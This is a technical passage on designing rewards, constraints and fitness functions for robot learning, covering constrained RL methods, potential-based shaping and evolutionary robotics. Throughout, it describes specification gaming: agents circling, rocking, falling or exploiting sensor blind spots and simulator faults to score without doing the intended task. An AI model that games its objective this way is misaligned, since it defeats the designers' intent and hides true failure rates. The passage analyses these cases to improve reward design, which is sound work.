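Without any constraint, the robot in Lee and colleagues' study broke the joint-speed limit 533 times per episode. The rescaled version of P3O reduced this to 0.49 and lost about 3% of the reward. However, the unconstrained policy had no penalty for joint speed either, so the comparison mostly shows that a robot will break a limit when its training includes neither a penalty nor a constraint for it.

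A fairer comparison, on a real robot with wheels on its legs, tested one policy with constraints and another with penalties for the same quantities. When the robot drove over a 20-centimetre block, the constrained policy slowed down before the drop, while the penalized one sped up. Both policies exceeded the speed and torque limits at times, but the penalized one exceeded them more.

*CaT* ("constraints as terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) replaced the multiplier with a simpler rule. Each time the robot breaks a limit, the training algorithm treats the episode as having ended with probability δ, which grows with the size of the violation. The simulation continues, but the algorithm multiplies the reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ.

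A violation therefore removes a fraction of the robot's future reward. If the robot earns 1 point a step and the discount factor is 0.99, its future reward is worth 100 points, and a δ of 0.05 removes 5. Doubling every reward also doubles this loss, so the balance stays the same. The method requires rewards that are never negative, because otherwise ending the episode could increase the robot's total reward.

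For a few hard limits, such as on knee collisions, δ can reach 1. For the others, its maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. A version in which every limit was hard earned exactly zero reward, as did one in which any violation ended the reward. An untrained robot is always breaking some limit, so it probably never received a reward to learn from.

In simulation on flat ground, CaT broke its torque limit 0.5% of the time and scored 683 points. The CaT team's version of rescaled P3O, the method that Lee and colleagues preferred, broke the limit 8% of the time and scored 593. The two studies used different robots and limits, so it is still unclear how the methods rank.

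Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested four trained policies of each kind on a real Solo-12 robot, with ten attempts per policy at each of four obstacles. With velocity tracking as the reward, the robot succeeded 79% of the time and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When they made velocity tracking a constraint too, success rose to 91%, but torque violations also rose, to 1.7%. Most of the difference in success came from climbing stairs sideways, where the first version often failed to step onto the stairs and succeeded on only 43% of attempts, compared with 85% for the second.

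In simulation, violations during training do no damage. A heavy robot that learns in the real world can't afford them, and a multiplier that starts near zero needs many updates before it is large enough to matter. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, therefore recalculate the weights at every step, with a method called ROGER. With a single limit, the weights are

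weight on penalty = (p/τ)², weight on task = 1 − (p/τ)²

where p is a cautious estimate of the quantity to limit and τ is its threshold. If the threshold for tilting is 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, an estimated tilt of 0.1 puts 25% of the weight on staying level and 75% on walking forward. At 0.18, the split is 81% to 19%, and at 0.2 or more the task has no weight at all.

They compared ROGER with other methods on a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot, over 500 training episodes repeated at least ten times. The counts cover the whole of training, not just the finished policy:

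| Method | Violations of the tilt limit | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |
| CRPO, which ignores the task whenever a limit is broken | 0 in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| Tuned fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |

A multiplier method let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees, while a well-chosen fixed penalty kept it almost as level as ROGER did. ROGER was faster than the fixed penalty, and with ROGER the designer chose a threshold in radians instead of searching for a weight.

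A real robot of the same weight then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of about an hour each. It never fell, stayed within the tilt limit and reached 0.3 metres per second after about 40 minutes. It learned short steps with little foot lift, which are safer while the robot is still experimenting. On a simulated one-legged hopper, which is far less stable, the method improved performance but could not guarantee that the hopper would never fall.

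Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite about 1,300, 960 and 300 violations per 1,000 episodes for three earlier constrained methods. The first two figures match results from Lee and colleagues, who counted fast joint movements by finished policies, not tilts or falls, so neither figure is comparable with ROGER's single violation. The unconstrained policy in Lee and colleagues' test had 533,000 violations per 1,000 episodes, so both constrained methods had over 99% fewer.

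It is also unclear how many constraints can be used when training a two-legged robot. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training became unstable as they added constraints, so they kept only two, on energy and on symmetrical movement. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer acceptable ways to move than a four-legged robot. Kim and colleagues did train the two-legged Atlas with eleven constraints, but only in simulation and with a different algorithm.

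### What the designer still has to choose

Limits in physical units, such as the energy cap, are easier to set than weights, but they do not remove the problem of proxies. The designer still decides what to measure, how to measure it and how much to allow.

Lee and colleagues tested four ways of measuring violations of the same speed limit. When any step on which a joint went too fast counted as 1, the robot broke the limit 0.53 times per episode. When violations were measured by the square of the excess speed, it broke the limit 2.77 times per episode, but by less on average (0.64 compared with 1.02). The results varied widely between episodes, but the direction makes sense because counting treats slight and severe excesses alike, while squaring gives slight ones almost no weight. Either measure could be right, depending on what damages the motor.

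A measurement can also miss part of the quantity that matters. Huang and colleagues could not measure the robot's total energy use directly, so they limited the mechanical power of the motors, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. A motor holding a bent knee in place has zero joint speed, so it adds nothing to the measured power, although it draws current and heats up. Their robot learned to walk with straighter knees, but the limit doesn't rule out a motionless pose that strains the motors.

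The delivery robot might exploit such a gap if only its front bumper detects contact and it can cross the crowd at an angle. On this angled route, it still hits someone on 2% of trips, but the bumper detects contact on only 0.3%. As soon as the multiplier rises above zero, the angled route scores higher than the other two routes. It takes 20 seconds and meets the 0.5% limit as measured by the bumper, so the multiplier falls again and training appears to have succeeded, even though the true collision rate is four times the limit.

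Both a fixed penalty and a constraint multiplier can lead a robot to exploit blind spots in the measured cost, but the multiplier may push harder towards this. A fixed penalty applies constant pressure to reduce the measured cost. A multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost is low enough, whether the robot achieves that by becoming safer or by finding a blind spot.

The limit can also become a target. The delivery robot's detour has a collision rate of 0.1%, but under a limit of 0.5% the multiplier method sends the robot through the crowd 21% of the time. That makes collisions five times as frequent as on the detour and saves an average of 1.3 seconds per trip. Any fixed penalty between 32 and 27,400 would have kept the robot on the detour. A logarithmic barrier helps because it still favours fewer collisions when the rate is below the limit. In Kim and colleagues' study, body contact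 on Raibo occurred on 0.2% of steps under a limit of 2.5%.

A limit on an average still permits bursts of the limited behavior. For example, a 2.5% limit on body contact allows 1.5 seconds of contact per minute, all of which could come from one fall.

Researchers set some of the published limits by judgement or trial and error. Kim and colleagues set the range of Atlas's hip joints from online videos of the robot, and their limits on slipping from training logs. Chane-Sane and colleagues limited how far the trunk could tilt, but only on flat ground, because a robot has to tilt to climb. When they applied this and other limits on style everywhere, success on the obstacle course fell from 79% to 34%.

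### When a penalty is the better tool

A penalty needs no change to the learning algorithm, while many constrained methods need an extra neural network to predict future costs. The extra network adds more programming work than computing time. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it added about 0.07 seconds to a training round that spent roughly 0.7 seconds on simulation. CaT doesn't need the extra network and requires changing only a few lines of code.

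Penalties are also the natural choice when the designer can put a price on what the agent uses up, such as electricity or tyre wear. A strict energy limit on each run would prevent the agent from using more even for an urgent delivery worth far more than the extra electricity.

A penalty also keeps working when no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the courtyard is so crowded that people walk into even a stationary robot on 1% of trips, and the detour leads to a collision on 1.1%. A limit of 0.5% is then impossible to meet. The multiplier keeps rising and passes 27,400 after several thousand rounds. Standing still then scores higher than delivering parcels, so the robot stops delivering but still breaks the limit. With a fixed penalty of 100, it would take the detour and deliver its parcels, and a test would show its collision rate.

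Designers can reduce this risk without giving up constraints. The simplest way is to cap the multiplier, which turns the limit back into a penalty once the multiplier reaches the cap. Kim and colleagues instead loosen the limit temporarily whenever the current policy breaks it. They set it just above the level the policy currently reaches, then tighten it as the policy improves, so even an untrained robot always has a limit it can meet. If the original limit is impossible to meet, the temporary one stops tightening, and the designer can see how close the robot came.

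## Terms that guide learning and change the best behaviour

Designers add penalties and limits to change what a robot ends up doing, and shaping terms to help it learn. A shaping term should make the best behaviour easier to find without changing which behaviour is best.

Robots need this help because success is often too rare to learn from. The delivery robot starts 20 metres from the door and, collisions aside, scores −10 on every failed trip, however close it gets. *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023) compared several rewards for a two-legged walker. Training came close to the best possible reward after about 200,000 steps when the reward included a term for forward speed, or one for moving through the stages of a stable gait in order. Training took longer with a sparse reward, which is zero on most steps, and the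 walking distance levelled off markedly lower.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

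Suppose each metre of approach earns 1 point and moving away loses none. A lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius brings the bicycle 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then 60 metres away again, so it earns 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points, once. After 17 laps, the circling bicycle has earned 1,020 points, and it can keep circling to earn more.

*Examples of AI's behaving badly*, an online list of such cases, includes a soccer-playing robot that David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. This reward has the same flaw, since the robot can touch the ball any number of times without trying to score.

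### Why a difference of potentials is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to write a guiding term that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. The shaping term for a step is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount factor. For the delivery robot, Φ could be minus the distance to the door in metres. Without discounting, the robot then gains 1 point for each metre it moves closer and loses 1 point for each metre it moves away.

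The proof adds up the shaping terms over an episode. For three steps, through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The quantity γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The cancellation works for any number of steps, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the general result, which in words is

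shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

for an episode of N steps. The robot's behaviour can't affect the first state. If the designer also sets the potential of the last state to zero, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. As Klassen notes, nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal too.

The table applies this to the delivery robot, assuming no collisions and no discounting. "Rocking" means repeatedly driving a metre towards the door and a metre back.

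| Behaviour | Original return | With 1 point per metre of approach, no loss for retreat | With Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver directly | 18 | 38 | 38 |
| Rock for a minute, then deliver | 12 | 62 | 32 |
| Rock until time runs out | −10 | 40 | 10 |
| Stand still | −10 | −10 | 10 |

With the one-sided bonus, the best policy is to rock for as long as possible and deliver at the last moment. The potential adds exactly 20 points to each behaviour's original score. Each cycle of rocking then earns 1 − 1 = 0 points from shaping and still loses 0.2 points for the time it takes.

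The theorem holds for any potential, but some help more than others. The ideal one is the best return the agent could still achieve from each state, which the designer doesn't know. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues approximated it for a grid in which 80% of moves go as intended and the rest go in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps remaining.

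### What the guarantee depends on

The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, including when time runs out. In the table, the robot that stands still therefore gains 20 points on its final step, when its potential rises from −20 to 0. Without this gain, the shaping would no longer add the same amount to every policy.

Grześ illustrates the problem with an agent that can finish in either of two states. The first is worth 0 points and has a potential of 1,000, while the second is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10. Entering the first earns 1000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above about 0.1. Leaving out the shaping term on the last step, as Grześ had earlier proposed, doesn't work because the states just before the end can have equally misleading potentials.

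The γ in the shaping term must also match the one in the return. With γ at 0.99, a robot standing still 20 metres from the door gains 0.99 × (−20) + 20, or 0.2 points, on every step. Waiting there can't increase its total, because the discounted shaping terms always add up to 20 in the end. Many designers leave γ out and reward the reduction in distance. A robot that gains a metre and gives it back one step later then keeps 0.01 points, because the loss comes later and counts for slightly less. The time penalty in the courtyard task easily outweighs this gain, but in a task without a time penalty, there might be nothing to offset it.

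Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping term without the potential form changes the best policy in some environment. The term may still be harmless in the environment the designer cares about. For example, a one-sided bonus of 0.1 points per metre of approach lacks the potential form, but the delivery robot would gain nothing by rocking, because each cycle would still lose 0.1 points overall. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theory by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

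The same function can act as a constraint if the reward uses its value, or as guidance if the reward uses its change. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid walking, distinguishes direct shaping, which adds the value of the function Φ on every step, from potential-based shaping, which adds only the change in Φ. Hao's field around the pillars used the value, subtracting up to 1.5 points for every step near a pillar, and it pushed the arm's path outwards as intended. If Hao had used the change instead, the arm would have lost 1.5 points on its way to a pillar's surface and regained them on its way out. The best path would again have passed just clear of the pillar.

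### When ending the episode is the better choice

*DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements. An episode ended when the character fell, so falling meant earning no reward for the remaining steps. Ending the episode early also kept the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

When most steps deduct points, the same rule encourages falling. Suppose 100 steps remain, each step deducts 0.1 points and a fall deducts 5. Continuing loses 10 points, so falling is better by 5. With fewer than 50 steps left, continuing would be better. If future points are discounted with γ at 0.99, the 100 steps deduct about 6.3 points and falling is still better, but with γ at 0.97 they deduct only about 3.2 and continuing is better.

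A large enough reward for reaching the goal outweighs this incentive, but only once the agent has learned to reach the goal. An untrained agent may learn to crash first. This could be why Hao's arm, which lost points for distance and time on every step, collided in every run when collisions ended the episode.

The most common repair is an alive bonus, a constant reward for each step the episode continues. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains legged robots from human movement, uses one to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. But success can also end an episode. If the delivery robot gets an alive bonus of 0.15 points a second, it earns a net 0.05 each second, so arriving 80 seconds early loses it 4 points. The best policy is then to deliver at the last moment. In the crash example, a bonus between 0.05 and 0.1 would make crashing worse than continuing for 100 steps, but still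 leave a reason to hurry.

A bonus for not falling can let a walking robot with no destination earn a high score by standing still. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) examined a standard simulated humanoid that earns 5 points for every step on which it hasn't fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 points. One earlier study had counted 2,500 points as success, which a motionless humanoid would reach in about 500 steps. On tasks with such bonuses, the random search found policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps. The researchers removed the bonus during training and kept it only for the final scores. They suggest that its designers expected policies to take random actions, which keep the body moving anyway.

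Another fix is to clip the reward at zero, so that no step scores worse than ending the episode. The 23-term walking reward of Bohlinger and Peters does this, then adds an alive bonus of 0.05 points a second after clipping, so even the worst possible step scores slightly more than having fallen. Before penalties and this bonus, a robot that follows its commands perfectly receives 3.05 points a second. If nothing else is wrong, one collision between its own parts lowers that by 2 points a second, a second collision at the same time lowers it by only the remaining 1.05, and a third has no further effect.

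Clipping favours behaviour that concentrates penalties in a few steps. Suppose a robot earns 3 points a step and a manoeuvre incurs 6 points of penalties. If the robot spreads the penalties evenly over two steps, it loses all 6 points. If it incurs them all on one step, it loses only 3, because that step's reward is clipped at zero.

Penalties also work badly with the method of Chane-Sane and colleagues, which multiplies the reward by 1 − δ when the robot breaks a limit. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* points out that this shrinks the penalties along with the task reward. A step with 1 point for the task and a 3-point penalty for motor power scores −2. If the robot also breaks a hard limit, δ is 1 and the score rises to 0. The paper therefore makes every term non-negative, for example by rewarding low power instead of penalizing high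 power. This adds a hidden alive bonus, because a reward of up to 1 point for low power is the same as a penalty of up to 1 point for high power plus 1 point on every step.

Some designers change how episodes end instead. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot that tilts more than 63 degrees has only a 1% chance per step of ending the episode. This gives it about 100 steps on average to recover its balance, so training can include those recoveries.

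Running out of time should be treated differently from failing. When an episode reaches its time limit, *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have received if the episode had continued. This raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20%. With such an estimate, the time limit no longer counts as an ending under the theorem, so the potential at that point should keep its normal value.

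### A reward for moving in a dead end

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small simulated car to get out of narrow dead ends. The car can't turn on the spot, so it often has to shuffle forwards and backwards, and a car that fears collisions may prefer to stay put. The reward gives 500 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash. On every step it also adds

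|v| + |ω| + v cos θ

where v is the speed, negative in reverse, ω is the turning rate and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the goal. Xiong and colleagues included the two absolute values to discourage freezing.

By themselves, those two terms reward movement of any kind. At full speed with the wheels fully turned, they add about 4.6 points a step, or nearly 2,300 over a 500-step episode, compared with 500 for the goal. The car doesn't need room to circle, because it can drive 10 centimetres forwards and 10 centimetres back along the same arc, and |v| and |ω| are equally high in both directions. The v cos θ term roughly cancels out over the two moves. Neither |v| nor |ω| is a difference of potentials, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that adding them leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

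Discounting narrows the gap between rocking and escaping. With the study's discount factor (γ) of 0.99, rocking forever is worth about 460 points. Successful escapes took 68 steps on average, and discounting over that many steps reduces the 500 points for escaping to about 255. Escaping therefore scores higher only if the car also earns about 4 points a step from movement on the way out, which is most of what the movement terms can provide. Because 22 steps of vigorous rocking earn as many points as one collision takes away, Xiong and colleagues' argument that collision penalties far exceed any gain from shaping holds for a single step but not for a long run of them.

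The trained car still escaped in about 72% of 900 trials on layouts it had never seen, compared with 37% for the best of three conventional planners. It hit something 5.1 times per episode on average, fewer than two of the planners but more than the third, which escaped only 7% of the time. Xiong and colleagues attribute the failures to very tight or irregular dead ends, where the car commits too early to a wrong turn, and to escapes that need many reversals. They don't report any aimless rocking. The car may have learned to escape before it learned to exploit the loophole. But Xiong and colleagues postponed tests that remove individual terms, so it is unknown whether the movement terms helped, did nothing or caused some of the failures.

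A much smaller bonus can serve the same purpose. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) gives a two-legged robot in a maze 0.02 points for each step on which it moves forward faster than 5 centimetres a second. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, so the robot would have to wander for 5,000 steps to earn as much from the bonus. The reward also includes a progress term, which is much larger than the bonus whenever the robot advances, and a penalty for spinning. A time penalty would also discourage freezing. At 0.1 points a step, the car in the dead end would lose at most 50 points an episode, too little to make a 500-point crash worthwhile.

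### Outcomes or guidance

The standard textbooks advise against most of these terms. Knox and colleagues report that Russell and Norvig recommend judging an agent by what its designers want achieved in the world, rather than by how they think it should behave. Sutton and Barto agree, and add that knowledge about good behaviour belongs in the agent's starting policy or its initial estimates of future reward. Researchers in autonomous driving often reward behaviour anyway, such as staying near the centre of the lane.

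Knox and colleagues mainly worry that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, so the designer sees only the benefit. They also explain why guidance is riskier than a penalty for something people actually want to avoid. If a car uses more fuel to avoid a collision, it gives up one thing people care about for another, and a correctly weighted reward produces the right trade-off. A penalty for changing lanes is guidance, because people don't care about lane changes in themselves, and it can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

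Practitioners reply that an agent that never succeeds learns nothing from a perfect measure of success, and the two-legged walker's shorter distances support this. Potential-based shaping partly satisfies both sides. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based term has the same effect on learning as using Φ as the initial estimate of future reward. This is very close to what Sutton and Barto recommend.

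But preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained simulated racing drones with two kinds of reward. The dense reward included the reduction in distance to the next gate on every step. The sparse one gave points only for passing gates and completing laps, apart from small penalties for abrupt turning and crashing. The table shows how often a drone trained alone completed three laps:

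| Track | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex | 98% | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On the open tracks, the dense reward also produced laps about 10% faster. On the tracks with obstacles, the drones had to fly away from a gate before they could reach it, and Pasumarti and colleagues blame the progress term for discouraging this. Yet the term is almost a difference of potentials, so a drone that backs away regains nearly all the lost points when it returns. During training, the drones probably never got past the initial loss of points to discover the gains beyond it.

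Pasumarti and colleagues then trained two drones against each other using the sparse reward, which favoured whichever drone was ahead. The resulting policy won 91% of its simulated races on average against policies trained in other ways, including on the tracks with obstacles. On real drones, with only three races per pairing, its average win rate equalled that of the policy trained alone with the dense reward, but it was the only policy to complete the real figure of eight with obstacles.

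They conclude that sparse rewards for the task itself are enough to produce agile flight. The reward is less sparse than that suggests, because a lap of the figure of eight takes about five seconds and includes six gate passes, so a competent drone scores more than once a second. A beginner has to reach only the next gate to score. The competitive reward also led to behaviour that nobody had specified. The drones slowed down once their opponent had crashed, which a reward for progress would have discouraged. They also learned to block. The reward penalised a drone for crashing but not for making its rival crash, and in one real race the leading drone swung wide at a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

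## Fitness functions for evolved robots

The racing drones' sparse reward still gave points several times a lap, whereas an evolutionary search gets only one score for a whole trial, so it can't credit single actions. If the delivery robot drives well for 19 seconds and then clips the door frame, a reinforcement learner can connect the lost reward with the last second. An evolutionary search only ranks that controller below one that arrived cleanly, and it keeps or drops the whole controller, including whatever made it drive well.

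Many evolutionary searches use only the ranking of the fitness scores. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, bred controllers for small wheeled robots in generations of 48. The ten best passed unchanged into the next generation, and the parents of the other 38 were drawn at random from the best 25. A controller that scored ten times as much as the runner-up had no better chance of becoming a parent, and doubling or squaring every score would not have affected selection.

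Other searches make a controller's number of offspring proportional to its score, so the size of the scores matters. A controller with 3 points has three times as many offspring as one with 1 point, but if the designer adds 10 points to both, it has only 18% more. Some searches rescale the scores first to counteract this.

A population is also good at finding rare loopholes. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) contrasts a population spread across the possible solutions with a single learner that always moves in the direction of greatest improvement. Each of Montes-Gonzalez's runs created about 5,700 controllers. If one new controller in 5,000 contained an exploit, a run would have about a 68% chance of producing at least one. A controller with an exploit would survive and breed for as long as it ranked in the top ten.

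Selection favours lucky controllers in the same way. The controller that scores best out of 48 over six trials probably does so partly because it had easy starting positions, so Montes-Gonzalez used 12 fresh trials to choose each run's champion and 100 more to measure its performance.

### How much of the solution the designer writes in

Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2009), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, sorted experiments by how much the designer had to know about the solution in advance. The table runs from the most knowledge to the least, with the delivery robot as an illustration:

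| Kind of fitness function | What it scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Match with recorded examples | Steering as a human operator did |
| Behavioural | How the robot acts | Turning when a front sensor detects someone |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill first, then harder ones | Driving straight, then avoiding people, then delivering |
| Tailored | Partial success, often combined with behavioural terms | Final distance from the door, plus time spent facing it |
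| Environmental incremental | The same result in harder and harder surroundings | Deliveries in an empty courtyard, then in a crowded one |
| Competitive | Results against other robots | Reaching the door before a rival |
| Aggregate | Only whether the task succeeded | Parcels delivered |

A robot with the behavioural score in the table evolves to turn when its sensor fires, which is not quite the same as evolving to avoid people. Tailored scores contain assumptions too. For example, scoring closeness to the door assumes that every metre of approach is progress, which is wrong if a wall is in the way. Nelson and colleagues found that behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common. They argue that behavioural and incremental functions mainly refine strategies the designer already had in mind, so evolving complex new behaviour will require aggregate scores in some form.

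Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, draw a related distinction between explicit and implicit fitness functions. An explicit function specifies the wanted behaviour in many terms, while an implicit one has few terms and leaves more of the behaviour to the robot and its surroundings. In their experiment, a robot gained a point for each step it spent on a grey patch while a lamp was on. It earned nothing for switching the lamp on, which it first had to do by crossing the opposite side of the arena.

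Having few terms doesn't bring a score closer to the true objective. Floreano and Urzelai describe an imaginary walking robot whose score is the sum of its motor activity and the reading of a sensor under its belly. The reading is highest when the belly is off the floor. The robot could measure both terms itself, and neither prescribes a gait. But Floreano and Urzelai point out that such robots might well dance without covering much distance.

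### A formula for driving without hitting walls

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved neural networks that drove a real two-wheeled robot, 55 millimetres across, around a looped corridor. The score for each step was

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

and the fitness was the average over the trial. Each variable runs from 0 to 1. V is the average speed at which the two wheels turn, in either direction. Δv is the difference between the wheels' speeds, counting forward as positive and backward as negative. The last variable, i, is the reading of the most active of eight infrared sensors, which rises as a wall gets closer.

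The formula shows what would score best without each factor:

| Factor | Highest when | Best behaviour if the factor is removed |
|---|---|---|
| V | The wheels turn fast | Standing still, away from the walls |
| 1 − √Δv | Both wheels turn at the same speed in the same direction | Spinning on the spot is as good as driving |
| 1 − i | No wall is near | Driving straight into a wall, if the wheels keep turning |

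The square root penalises even slight turns heavily. A wheel-speed difference of 0.01 removes 10% of the step's score, and a difference of 0.25 removes 50%. A robot that turns in one step with a difference of 0.25 loses half a step's score, but spreading the same turn over 25 steps with a difference of 0.01 reduces its score by two and a half steps' worth. Leaving aside speed and walls, the formula scores straight runs with sharp corners higher than gentle curves.

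The robot learned to drive around the corridor in fewer than 100 generations of about 40 minutes each. By about the fiftieth generation, the best controllers completed laps without touching the walls. They drove at about three quarters of full speed, although V rewards higher speeds. The networks updated the motors only about three times a second, so a faster robot would probably have come too close to the walls before it could react.

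Nelson and colleagues class this formula as behavioural because it measures wheel motion and sensor readings, not where the robot goes. A robot that drove back and forth along one straight stretch could score about as well as one that completed laps. The robot's body probably helped to prevent this, since it had six sensors in front and only two behind. Controllers that drove backwards tended to get stuck in corners and soon died out.

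Floreano and Mondada's later experiment, *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, removed the middle factor and scored V(1 − i). They noted that a robot could now do reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. They also gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps and recharged instantly on a black patch in one corner, and they capped its life at 150 steps. The score accumulated over the robot's life, except while it was on the patch. A robot that spun in the open could score at most 50 points before its battery ran out, while one that kept recharging could score points for up to three times as long.

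The evolved robots found the charger and returned to it periodically, although the fitness formula has no term for the battery or the charger. The designers had also changed the robots' environment, which is why a simpler formula led to more complex behaviour.

### Multiplying terms or adding them

Most of the rewards described so far add their terms, while this formula multiplies them. The difference is large when a behaviour does very well on some terms and fails completely on another. The values below are illustrative:

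| Behaviour | Speed | Straightness | Clearance | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in the open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Spinning in the open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Pushing against a wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Driving along the corridor | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.95 | 0.27 |

If the terms are added, all three useless behaviours (standing still, spinning and pushing) score higher than driving. Changing the weights doesn't help, because driving beats standing still only if the weights on straightness and clearance total less than 1.875 times the weight on speed, and it beats both spinning and pushing only if they total more than 2.5 times that weight. Multiplying the terms ranks driving first without any weights, because a zero in any term makes the whole score zero.

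Multiplying fitness terms also has drawbacks. If every robot in the first generation ends up pressed against a wall, they all score zero and selection can't favor the faster ones. The designer also has to keep every factor from going negative, since the product of two negative factors is positive.

The protection applies only within a step, because the step scores are still averaged over the trial. A robot can therefore make up for hitting walls by moving fast enough on other steps. Suppose one robot scores 0.5 on 95% of steps but touches a wall, and so scores zero, on the other 5%. Its average is 0.475, which beats a careful robot that scores 0.4 on every step and never touches anything.

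Floreano and Urzelai warn that weighting and combining terms gets harder as their number grows. A designer can instead leave the scores separate and keep every controller that no other controller matches or beats on all of them. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* argues that this produces more varied behaviour and avoids some of the dead ends that combined scores create. This method would still keep the controller that stands still in the table above, because driving scores worse on both straightness and clearance. The designer would also have to choose among the controllers that were kept.

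### Bodies that fall instead of walking

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. In one, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together, scoring each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

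A tall creature can score well on average speed by falling over. When a uniform tower topples, its centre ends up half the tower's height to one side, so a 10-metre tower averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. The fault was in the score, not the simulated physics, because the score counted movement powered by the creature's starting height. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to collapse before measurement began.

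Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high, but they were long poles with a heavy head that kicked off and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

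Both problems came from the score. A score based on how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting point would give the tower nothing and the falling pole very little. But it would also reward a creature that starts folded up and merely unfolds.

Evolved robots can also score well because of faults in the simulator. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that calculation errors built up and propelled them through the water. In another project, soft-bodied robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator take larger time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator corrected this by pushing them back up, which made the robots vibrate across the floor. Speed was a reasonable thing to score in both cases, so the researchers had to correct the physics instead of the fitness function.

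### Limits that nobody wrote down

In other cases the score and the physics both worked, but the designer had assumed a limit without stating it. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage within two minutes, so they first built a large collection of gaits in simulation. Their search grouped gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest one it found in each group. They expected the group in which no foot ever touched the ground to stay empty, but the search found a gait for it in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The flip itself didn't count, because the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second.

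Nobody had stated that the robot must stay upright. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, since a robot with broken feet might need such a gait. Lehman and colleagues list the gait among the valid solutions that exceeded expectations.

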